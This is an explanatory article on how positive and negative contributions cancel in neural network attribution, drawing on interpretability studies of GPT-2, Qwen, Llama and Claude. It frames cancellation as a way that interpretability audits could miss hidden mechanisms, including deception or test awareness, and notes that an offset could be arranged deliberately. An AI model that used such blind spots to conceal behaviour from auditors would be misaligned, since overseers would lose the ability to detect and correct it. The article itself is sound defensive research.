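# Cancellation and negative contributions in attributing neural network behaviour

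## What is cancellation in an attribution, and why does it matter?

Attribution means dividing a neural network's output among the parts that produced it. A researcher picks an output to explain, such as a language model's preference for one answer over another, and an attribution method gives each part a number that is positive if the part pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Cancellation happens when numbers of opposite sign offset each other. Two parts can each have a large effect while their numbers sum to zero, so an attribution that reports only the sum makes it look as if neither part had any effect.

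Cancellation has been a known problem since at least 2017, when Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed a rule that treats positive and negative terms separately because they can cancel. The problem matters more now. Many researchers who study the internals of models hope their findings will help to detect and control dangerous behaviour, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A safety check that relied on attribution scores would miss anything that cancellation hid in those scores.

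### How a transformer adds up its output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer takes the stream as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Part of a layer's work falls to attention heads, which mostly move information between positions, and the rest to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. No layer overwrites the stream, so Barez and colleagues can write its final state as a plain sum:

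final stream = token representation + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

A component is any part of the network that gets its own score in an attribution. It can be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, or it can be a learned feature, meaning a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept.

At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw number for each possible next token. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. Attribution explains a single number, commonly the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. In a common test sentence, John and Mary go to a store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone. The logit difference is then the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

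Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score more than the alternatives, partly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so whatever a component adds to the stream adds a definite amount to the score. For example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the difference in favour of Mary, whatever the rest of the model does. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a component's share of a probability depends heavily on what the other components have already done.

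The sum is slightly more complicated in practice because transformers rescale the stream before each layer, by a factor that depends on the stream's contents. For one fixed input, that factor is a fixed number, so contributions still add. Some recent models also change how the stream works. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries four streams in parallel, with learned weights that set how much each layer takes from and adds to each one, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) covers a design that replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not work directly on models with several. But if an analyst holds the learned weights at the values they take on one input, the final state is again a sum of component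 outputs, each multiplied by a known factor, so positive and negative terms can still offset each other.

The word "residual" has two unrelated meanings here. In the literature on decomposition, a residual is the part of a change that a method does not assign to any cause. The residual stream is the running total itself, and only its full name distinguishes it from the other kind of residual.

### Baselines, ablation and patching

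A head's contribution is defined only relative to a baseline, the reference input or activation used for comparison. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* that changing the baseline changes the question that the attribution answers. Contributions measured from a blank image explain a classifier's output itself, while those measured from a second photograph explain why the two photographs get different outputs.

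The simplest experiment is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activation (the values it produces on a given input) with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measures how the score changes. Ablation is blunt because an activation may carry many kinds of information, and replacing it removes all of them at once.

Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run of the same model on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, the researcher runs it on a matching prompt about the Louvre and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one of those activations pasted in, and checks how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's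 location, so the patch changes only which landmark it is.

Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests are asymmetric because a late component's clean activation already contains the results of everything before it. Denoising that one component can therefore restore the behaviour while the earlier components it relied on stay corrupted.

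Under either procedure, the rest of the model recomputes after the patch. The change therefore has a direct effect on the output, straight through the residual stream, and an indirect effect, through later components that respond to the altered stream. These two effects can have opposite signs, so they can cancel within a single component's score.

Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component, and the bill grows quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is the calculation that gives the gradient, or how fast the score would change as each activation changes. For each component the estimate is

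estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect with a linear approximation, although the network is nonlinear. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat activation patching as the reference and trace most of the estimate's error to the nonlinear response of the layers downstream of the patch.

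Papers differ on the sign of a contribution, which matters a lot for studying cancellation. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched score from the original, so a helpful head gets a positive value. Kramár and colleagues subtract the original score from the patched one, then take the absolute value because they want to know how much a component matters, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the score. Here, a contribution is positive when the component raises the score and negative when it lowers it.

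### Net contribution, gross contribution and their ratio

Given a set of signed contributions, three figures describe how far they offset each other:

- net contribution = the sum of the contributions with their signs
- gross contribution = the sum of their absolute values
- cancellation ratio = gross contribution ÷ absolute net contribution

Liu and colleagues use the same quantities to study how positive and negative routes combine in image classifiers. The ratio of gross to net contribution is 1 when every contribution has the same sign, and it rises as the positive and negative contributions come closer to balancing. It has no finite value when the net contribution is exactly zero. Contributions of +0.020 and −0.019 give a ratio of 39 even though both are trivial, so the ratio should be read alongside the gross contribution.

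Take a network with two layers and four components, and let the score measure how strongly the network favours some unwanted answer.

| Layer | Component | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +3.0 |
| 1 | B | −3.0 |
| 2 | C | +2.5 |
| 2 | D | −0.5 |

Positive contributions total 5.5 and negative contributions total 3.5 in magnitude, so the net contribution is 2.0 and the gross contribution is 9.0. Dividing gross by net gives a cancellation ratio of 4.5. The negative contributions cancel nearly two thirds of the positive ones.

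Scoring the same network by layer gives layer 1 a score of 0 and layer 2 a score of 2.0. Net and gross are then both 2.0, so the ratio drops to 1, the value for a network with no cancellation. Both the layer scores and the component scores have completeness, meaning that they sum exactly to the change they explain, so checking the sum would not show an analyst that the layer scores hide cancellation. In general, adding contributions together before taking absolute values can reduce the gross figure but never increase it, and it leaves the net figure unchanged. Coarser scoring therefore lowers the ratio or leaves it the same.

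Removal experiments run into the same difficulty. Suppose that removing a component sets its contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so there is no interaction (the part of an effect that exists only because two things change together). Removing A alone lowers the score from 2.0 to −1.0, and removing B alone raises it from 2.0 to 5.0. Each removal changes the score by 3.0, more than removing C or D would. Removing A and B together leaves the score at 2.0. An experimenter who ablates components one at a time would therefore find that A and B are the two most influential parts of the network, but would see no effect from ablating layer 1 as a whole.

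Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, as a rule of thumb, starting with coarse patches and then moving to finer ones. This saves a lot of computation, but an analyst who scored the example by layer and then examined only the layers with large scores would miss A.

Components with negative contributions can also make the usual measure of success misleading. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of components that accounts for a behaviour, and judge it by how much of the score it recovers. In the example, A alone yields 3.0, or 150 per cent of the full score, although it leaves out C and both components that push the other way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in real models, where finding half the positive components and none of the negative ones can look like complete success. In 2024 they called the problem unsolved.

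### What an auditor stands to miss

An auditor examines a model's internals to learn how it will behave on untested inputs. If the network in the example gives the unwanted answer whenever the score exceeds 4.0, it passes on the tested input, where the score is 2.0. But on another input where B contributes nothing and the other components contribute the same amounts as before, the score would rise to 5.0 and the network would give the unwanted answer. The auditor could not have seen this risk in the layer scores. The component scores would have shown that A adds 3.0 towards the unwanted answer and that only B offsets it, so the auditor could have asked what B depends on.

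Components that offset each other on one input may not do so on another, and how often this happens in real networks is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues analysed pairs of attention heads in an image classifier on 50 pictures of pill bottles. They found patterns of positive and negative contributions that changed in size, and sometimes reversed sign, from one picture to another. They make no claim about what the patterns mean, but the finding counts against assuming that an offset measured on one input will hold on the next. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly caution that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment.

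Cancellation can still occur when contributions are averaged over many prompts, and the averaging can add to it. A component that contributes +3.0 on half the prompts and −3.0 on the other half has an average contribution of zero. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their estimates, but the resulting averages don't show whether a component's contribution was positive or negative.

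However, a high cancellation ratio is not evidence of a fault, because offsetting is an ordinary way to compute. In the retina, as Liu and colleagues recount, inhibition cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform, and the uncancelled signal marks the edges. Such arrangements are hard to discover because their net effect is zero. A related mechanism detects moving objects by suppressing responses to motion shared by the whole visual field. It is only two synapses further on, but neuroscientists took decades longer to find it. A high ratio with a large gross contribution shows an auditor where to look, but whether the opposing components are harmful depends on what they do.

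Energy economists faced a similar accounting problem when explaining changes in a country's energy use. Economic growth raises consumption while better efficiency lowers it, so a small total change can hide large effects from both. Over several decades, they designed formulas that divide the whole change among its causes and leave no residual.

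## Where have offsetting components been found, and do any matter for safety?

Researchers have found components that offset each other in language models of several sizes and ages. Whether this should worry an auditor depends on its effects. The offsetting may simply exist as an ordinary part of how a network computes, it may have led researchers to publish a wrong explanation of a model's behaviour, or it may have hidden a dangerous mechanism in a deployed model. The evidence for each possibility is weaker than for the one before it.

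### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how it completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

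To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a component sends along one chosen route only. They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits, using activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had been pushing the output towards "Mary". They then traced backwards to the heads that those heads depended on, which gave a circuit of 26 heads.

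An attention head gives each position a weight and attends to the tokens at the positions with the largest weights, meaning that it takes most of its information from there. At the end of the sentence, three name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and produce the answer by raising the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested whether this was general copying by feeding the heads other names. The input name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

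On their own, the name movers might copy "John" instead. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) prevent this. They attend to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that makes the name movers attend less to both mentions of John. The signal carries the name and, more importantly, the position where it first occurred, which earlier heads supply. S-inhibition heads inhibit attention rather than a logit. Patching them lowers the logit difference, so despite their name, they contribute positively to Mary's lead.

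Wang and colleagues discovered backup name mover heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had compensated, an effect researchers now call self-repair. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight most influential of these heads as backups, although only four closely resemble the original name movers.

Two negative name mover heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, attend to the same names as the name movers but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, about as reliably as the name movers raise it. The name movers outweigh them, so the model still gets the answer right. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

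Wang and colleagues found that a simpler circuit, with neither negative heads nor backup heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while their 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. To test whether each circuit included everything that matters, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two scores stayed close. The simpler circuit failed this test on random sets of heads, and the 26-head circuit passed. But when they searched step by step for sets that would break the 26-head circuit, its score differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score.

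### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what L10H7 does on ordinary text, where its role has little to do with names. The head stops the model from repeating words that earlier layers have copied too readily. Take a prompt that reads "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war":

1. Earlier layers start to predict "love", because the word has already appeared in the text.
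2. L10H7 attends back to that earlier "love". The model's current prediction determines where the head attends.
3. The head writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" more probable.

In the name task, the same three steps work against the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 finds "Mary" earlier in the sentence and lowers its logit. From this task alone, the head would seem to favour wrong answers. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 also opposes repetition more strongly than any other head in the model when the text is a repeated string of random tokens, which is evidence against any explanation specific to names.

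They tested the second and third steps on the head's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it attends to and what it writes. For 95.72 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a state that predicts the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. For 84.70 per cent, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Both calculations are idealised because they involve one token at a time. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 per cent of cases.

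To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head down until it could only suppress tokens that the model was already predicting. They then compared the result with ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with the stripped-down head ÷ change in predictions with the head ablated)

The study measured each change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The share averaged 76.9 per cent over web text like GPT-2's training data. This result describes one head out of 144, and the study does not explain exactly when or how strongly that head acts in a given context.

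Lowering confidence can make a model better calibrated, so that its probabilities match how often it is right. Training penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the word that came next. Raising the probability of a correct word from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore reduces the penalty by almost nothing, while pushing equally hard towards a wrong word increases it a lot. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, but L10H7 makes it less overconfident.

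McDougall and colleagues say the head may have formed only to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a by-product. They also considered whether negative heads form because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read in tokens and to score possible next tokens. Sharing the matrix could make the model more likely to repeat the current token, and negative heads might counter that. However, they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

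Later work found that the negative heads' effects depend on the rest of the circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) retested the circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts. L10H7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25 and L11H10 lowered it by 0.83, but both effects halved when the researchers ablated a single S-inhibition head, and L10H7 raised the logit difference once the name movers were removed.

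### Forbidden words in a newer model

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found opposing components in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that is far larger than GPT-2 small. Rana was studying whether the model obeys a prohibition, which bears more on safety than picking the right name. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word more often when the word would have been more likely without the prohibition. Across 40,000 answers, it did so 5 per cent of the time when that probability was below 20 per cent, and 44 per cent of the time when it was 80 per cent or more.

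In the last of the model's 28 layers, the MLP raised the forbidden word's logit and attention lowered it. On the prompts with the strongest pull, the MLP contributed +9.7 on average and attention −1.2 when the model obeyed, compared with +12.4 and −0.8 when it disobeyed. Treating each pair as the only two contributions gives cancellation ratios of about 1.3 and 1.1. Attention therefore offset only a small part of the MLP's contribution, even when the model obeyed.

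These figures cover only the forbidden word's own logit, so they don't measure how much the instruction works by raising the logits of other words. Rana tested the late layers more directly by replacing their activations with those from a run without the prohibition. Where the model had obeyed, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38. Where it had disobeyed, the probability fell by up to 0.15, so the prohibition itself seems to have made the forbidden word more likely in those cases.

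### How preference training reduces toxicity

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) corrects a published explanation that had overlooked opposing components. Developers often finish training a language model on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Earlier in 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues had proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by turning down a few toxic neurons, each of which pushes the output towards offensive words. Lee is also a co-author of the correction.

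Yang and colleagues tested this account on four models: GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They then gave the original and trained versions 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic replies, and used a separate classifier to score the replies' toxicity from 0 to 1.

To score individual neurons, the researchers also needed a measure of toxicity inside the model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction in the residual stream along which toxic and non-toxic text differ. Each neuron adds its own vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so its contribution along that direction is

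toxic projection = activation × (neuron's vector · probe direction)

The dot product in brackets is positive if the vector points towards toxicity and negative if it points away. Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons in each model that pointed most directly towards toxicity and set their activations in the original model to the average values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5 per cent (Gemma) and 24 per cent (GPT-2 Medium) of the drop in toxicity that DPO achieves.

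DPO had shifted neurons throughout the MLPs, most of them only a little. Depending on the model, 52 to 58 per cent of neurons lowered their toxic projection and the rest raised it. Within each layer, the increases cancelled much of the decrease. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that lowered their projection into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The earlier account had considered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, those neurons have little effect by themselves.

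| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.496 |
| 7 neurons linked to recognisably toxic words patched | 0.491 |
| 256 most toxic-aligned neurons patched | 0.488 |
| Whole group behind the earlier account patched (about 61,000 neurons) | 0.488 |
| All four groups patched (about 240,000 neurons) | 0.278 |
| After DPO | 0.241 |

The four groups together reproduce about 85 per cent of DPO's effect, and the seven toxic neurons reproduce 2 per cent. Patching 240,000 neurons should do more than patching seven whether or not any neurons oppose each other, so the 61,000 neurons in the earlier account's own group are a better test. Patching all of them did no more than patching 256. The table does not show each group's separate share, because Yang and colleagues added the groups one after another. The last group produced the largest drop in the toxicity score, although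 all four lowered the toxic projection by similar amounts, so the score evidently does not respond in proportion to the projection.

Patching only the neurons that moved the other way made all four models more toxic. Llama's toxicity score rose from 0.496 to 0.536 and GPT-2 Medium's from 0.545 to 0.853, although GPT-2 Medium also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The four groups exclude these neurons by definition, which is probably why patching the groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral.

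The opposing neurons are less clearly a mechanism than L10H7, a single head with an identifiable job. Small random changes would also raise the projection of about half the neurons and lower that of the other half. Yang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the shift in a neuron's activation and how closely its vector aligned with toxicity, and they describe the shifts as largely random. DPO's effect seems to come from a slight imbalance among very many small changes. The earlier explanation failed partly because it left out neurons that point away from toxicity, and partly because it attributed the effect to a few large contributions rather than many small ones.

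A simple imitation of DPO supports this account. Yang and colleagues shifted the activations of 55 per cent of Llama's neurons by 1 per cent each, downwards for neurons that point towards toxicity and upwards for those that point away. Toxicity fell to 0.241, the same score as after DPO, but text quality also fell somewhat. They infer that DPO only thinly masks what the model learned earlier, so small disruptions anywhere in the network could make it toxic again. That would matter for safety, but their experiments did not test it directly.

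### Known entities and the default refusal

Inhibition between components can also determine whether a model makes things up. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic identified part of what prevents such hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use. They broke the model's activity down into learned features and traced how the features affect one another. Features that respond to almost any question activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. When the question concerns someone or something familiar, "known entity" features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

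For example, the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers and entities in the Batkin case, the model named a sport seemingly at random. Some of the same features were active in an ordinary hallucination, where the model credited a well-known AI researcher with a paper by other people. The AI researcher's name was familiar enough to activate them even though the model lacked the answer, and inhibiting them made the model decline to answer. Most of these interventions had to be strong relative to the features' normal activity, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism.

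*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported a related mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Its experiments used directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognises an entity. Steering along these directions could make the chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cancellation happens one step before the output. A "can't answer" feature receives positive input by default and negative input when a name is familiar. If the negative input is strong enough, the feature stays inactive and contributes nothing to the answer. Attributing only the final output would therefore not show that a refusal had been possible or what had prevented it. The researchers could see the inhibition because they compared a familiar name with an unfamiliar one and attributed the activity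 of the "can't answer" features themselves.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, appears to attempt an answer by default and refuse only when something switches refusal on, which is the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 factual questions. It answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, all of them about matters after its training data ended. Kazei searched 32,768 learned features and found one that triggers the opening words of a refusal, but none that marks a wrong answer. The evidence is incomplete because the features accounted for only about half of the variation in the model's internal states.

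Kazei also pushed the model's internal state towards refusal on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. With a strong enough push, every reply began like a refusal, but in about two-thirds of them the model went on to answer. Kazei suggests that the final stages of training determine which behaviour is the default. If so, an auditor who finds an inhibitory link in one model cannot assume that it exists in another.

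### Has cancellation hidden a dangerous mechanism?

The closest example of cancellation hiding a danger comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model that made false statements when an inhibitory link misfired. However, hallucination was already obvious from the model's answers, so cancellation had not concealed it. To show concealment, a study would need to find a mechanism whose parts offset each other on the inputs auditors had examined, and another input on which the offset fails and the model does something harmful. None of these studies reports such a mechanism.

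They did not set out to find it, either. Wang et al. and McDougall et al. studied benign text in GPT-2, and Yang et al. ran DPO themselves for the experiment. Rana and Kazei studied failures visible in the output. Kazei did not test whether admitting ignorance and refusing a harmful request rely on the same direction in the model's activations, so we can infer little from those results about safeguards against misuse. None of the five studies examined deception or a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A suppressed mechanism of either sort would be harder to notice from outputs alone. Someone could also, in principle, arrange an offset deliberately.

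Researchers usually start from a behaviour they can see and look for the components behind it. This approach tends to find opposing components that have some visible effect on the output, such as making the model less confident about "Mary" than it could be. It is much less likely to find components that offset each other almost completely on every input anyone has tried. The lack of a dangerous case in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

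## How does cancellation lead a scoring method to miss a component?

An auditor could search a model without starting from a visible behaviour by scoring every component and inspecting those with the largest scores. Cancellation can make this search miss important components. Sometimes a fast estimate is far from what activation patching would have measured, and a better estimate solves the problem. In other cases the estimate is accurate, but the quantity it estimates is a sum in which large effects offset each other.

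### Direct and indirect effects that offset each other

Attribution patching estimates a component's contribution by multiplying a change in activation by a gradient. The gradient adds up the effects along every route from the component to the output, so the estimate is a direct part plus an indirect part that passes through later layers. The direct part is usually accurate, but the indirect part is less so because those layers respond nonlinearly.

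This error matters most when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.5, so its true total is 0.5. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it gets −4.95 and a total of 0.05, which is 90 per cent too low.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a remedy called GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recalculates the estimate for every component, and repeats this for each of the model's L layers. The component's score is then

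GradDrop score = (|estimate without layer 1| + … + |estimate without layer L|) ÷ (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes its whole effect. Suppose the model has 12 layers and a single later layer carries the entire indirect effect. Dropping that layer gives 5.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.05. The GradDrop score is (5.0 + 10 × 0.05) ÷ 11 = 0.5.

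This score equals the true total only by coincidence. In a 24-layer model, the same component would score 0.27. If attribution patching had correctly estimated the total at 0.5, the component would score 0.91 in the 12-layer model. GradDrop is useful because it ranks the component higher, which makes an analyst more likely to check it with activation patching.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a matching prompt about Beijing. For the three most seriously underrated neurons that GradDrop corrected, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with 10 in the example above. A ratio far above 1 means that indirect effects removed most of the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the cancellation was between indirect routes. These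 results are evidence that the failure happens, but three neurons on one pair of prompts are too few to estimate how often. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompts.

The full AtP\* method adds a second correction for attention. When a head already gives one position nearly all its weight, the gradient is close to zero even if a patch would move that weight elsewhere. AtP\* therefore recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. This correction accounted for most of the improvement on attention components in the same Barcelona test, though the problem it fixes is unrelated to cancellation.

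AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also put an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component it missed. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This method relies on effects being roughly additive.

GradDrop followed by activation patching would still miss a component whose direct and indirect effects are +5.0 and −5.0. GradDrop would flag the component, but activation patching would then measure a total effect of zero, and the analyst would dismiss the flag as a false alarm. To avoid this, the analyst would have to record the direct effect separately, which takes little compute even for every component.

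Effects can also cancel within a single attention head. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's weight lowers the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show what this does to the gradient for position j:

gradient = weight of j × sum over other positions k of [weight of k × (value of j − value of k)]

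Here "value" means how much the output score rises per unit of weight on that position. If two positions share all the weight and carry the same information, the difference and the gradient are both zero, even though the output depends on that information. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), calculates the gradient as if the head spread its attention more evenly. The sum then includes positions with different information, and the gradient is no longer zero.

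### Large errors in small estimates

When a component's effects nearly cancel, even a modest error can exceed the estimate itself. Zhang and Wang try to detect and repair such errors by adding the next term of the approximation:

corrected estimate = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

Curvature is how fast the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. For an activation made of many numbers it is a large matrix, but the calculation needs only one product involving that matrix, which takes one extra backward pass. The ratio of the two terms gives a warning sign:

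reliability score = |second term| ÷ |first term|

Despite its name, a high reliability score means the estimate is unreliable. The score grows without bound as the first term approaches zero. In the earlier example, attribution patching gave 0.05 when the true value was 0.5. If the second term supplied the missing 0.45, the reliability score would be 9. With an estimate of 5.0, the same second term would give a score of only 0.09.

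Zhang and Wang recommend correcting components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about a third of those had errors that large.

A high score doesn't distinguish a component that does nothing from one whose large effects offset each other, because both have estimates near zero. Zhang and Wang report that the score separates good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly for the three-quarters of components with the largest true effects. They don't claim this for the remaining quarter, where nearly cancelled components are likely to be.

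A simpler correction would use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which is worse than no correction. Because of this gap, Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the downstream layers, where indirect effects also arise.

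The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one about Mary and John, and in the factual task the model completes statements of fact. The five-step version splits the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
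|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, the patch was too large for a single step, so the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual questions, most of the error remained even after five steps. With the same amount of compute, the five-step version was about as accurate as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path between the two activations. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying Integrated Gradients to each head separately in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days of GPU time per task.

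The table covers only heads with large total effects, so it gives little information about heads whose totals are small because of cancellation. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest effect on the name task under activation patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

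The study also compared its correction with AtP\* on attention heads in Pythia-410M. Median error was 4.4 per cent for attribution patching, 2.9 per cent for AtP\* and 1.0 per cent for the correction. But Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original, so the comparison may not be fair.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the total of 0.5 in the earlier example, not the +5.0 and −4.5 that sum to it.

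### Averages over prompts and sums over positions

Researchers usually average a component's effect over many prompts, and the result depends heavily on whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose two components have these effects on four prompts:

| Component | Effects | Absolute value taken after averaging | Absolute value taken before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3, +3, −3, −2 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
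| Q | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

P ranks above Q in the last column but below it in the column before. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives each component's cancellation ratio across prompts, which is 11 for P and 1 for Q.

Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging in their fast estimate, but after averaging when they define a component's true contribution. P could therefore get a high estimate and then fail the check against activation patching. They acknowledge a related problem that they saw in a few cases, where a component that matters only for one particular name gets little credit in an average over many names.

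They also measured how much effects cancel across 120 prompts of the name task, in Pythia models of several sizes, and found frequent cancellation. Their "cancellation ratio" equals 1 minus the reciprocal of the ratio used here. It runs from 0 for no cancellation to 1 for complete cancellation, and P would score 0.91. They did not test how many components an analyst would miss by averaging first.

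The drawback of taking absolute values before averaging is that random errors no longer cancel out. If a component has no effect but each estimate is off by 0.2 in either direction, its average absolute score stays at 0.2 however many prompts the analyst adds. An analyst who records both the signed and absolute averages can see which components have consistent effects and which change sign.

The same problem arises within a single prompt. An attention head operates at every token position, and a method that gives the head one score may add up its effects across all of them. If the head contributes +2.0 at one name and −2.0 at another, the sum is zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by scoring each component separately at each position. This multiplies the number of scores by the length of the prompt and makes averaging across prompts harder, because the fifth token of one prompt may be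 unrelated to the fifth token of another.

### Circuits built from the highest scores

An analyst with accurate signed scores can still lose the negative components by keeping only the highest scores. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on how the analyst judges the resulting circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that separates two goals which earlier studies had often mixed up. Both of its measures start from faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces:

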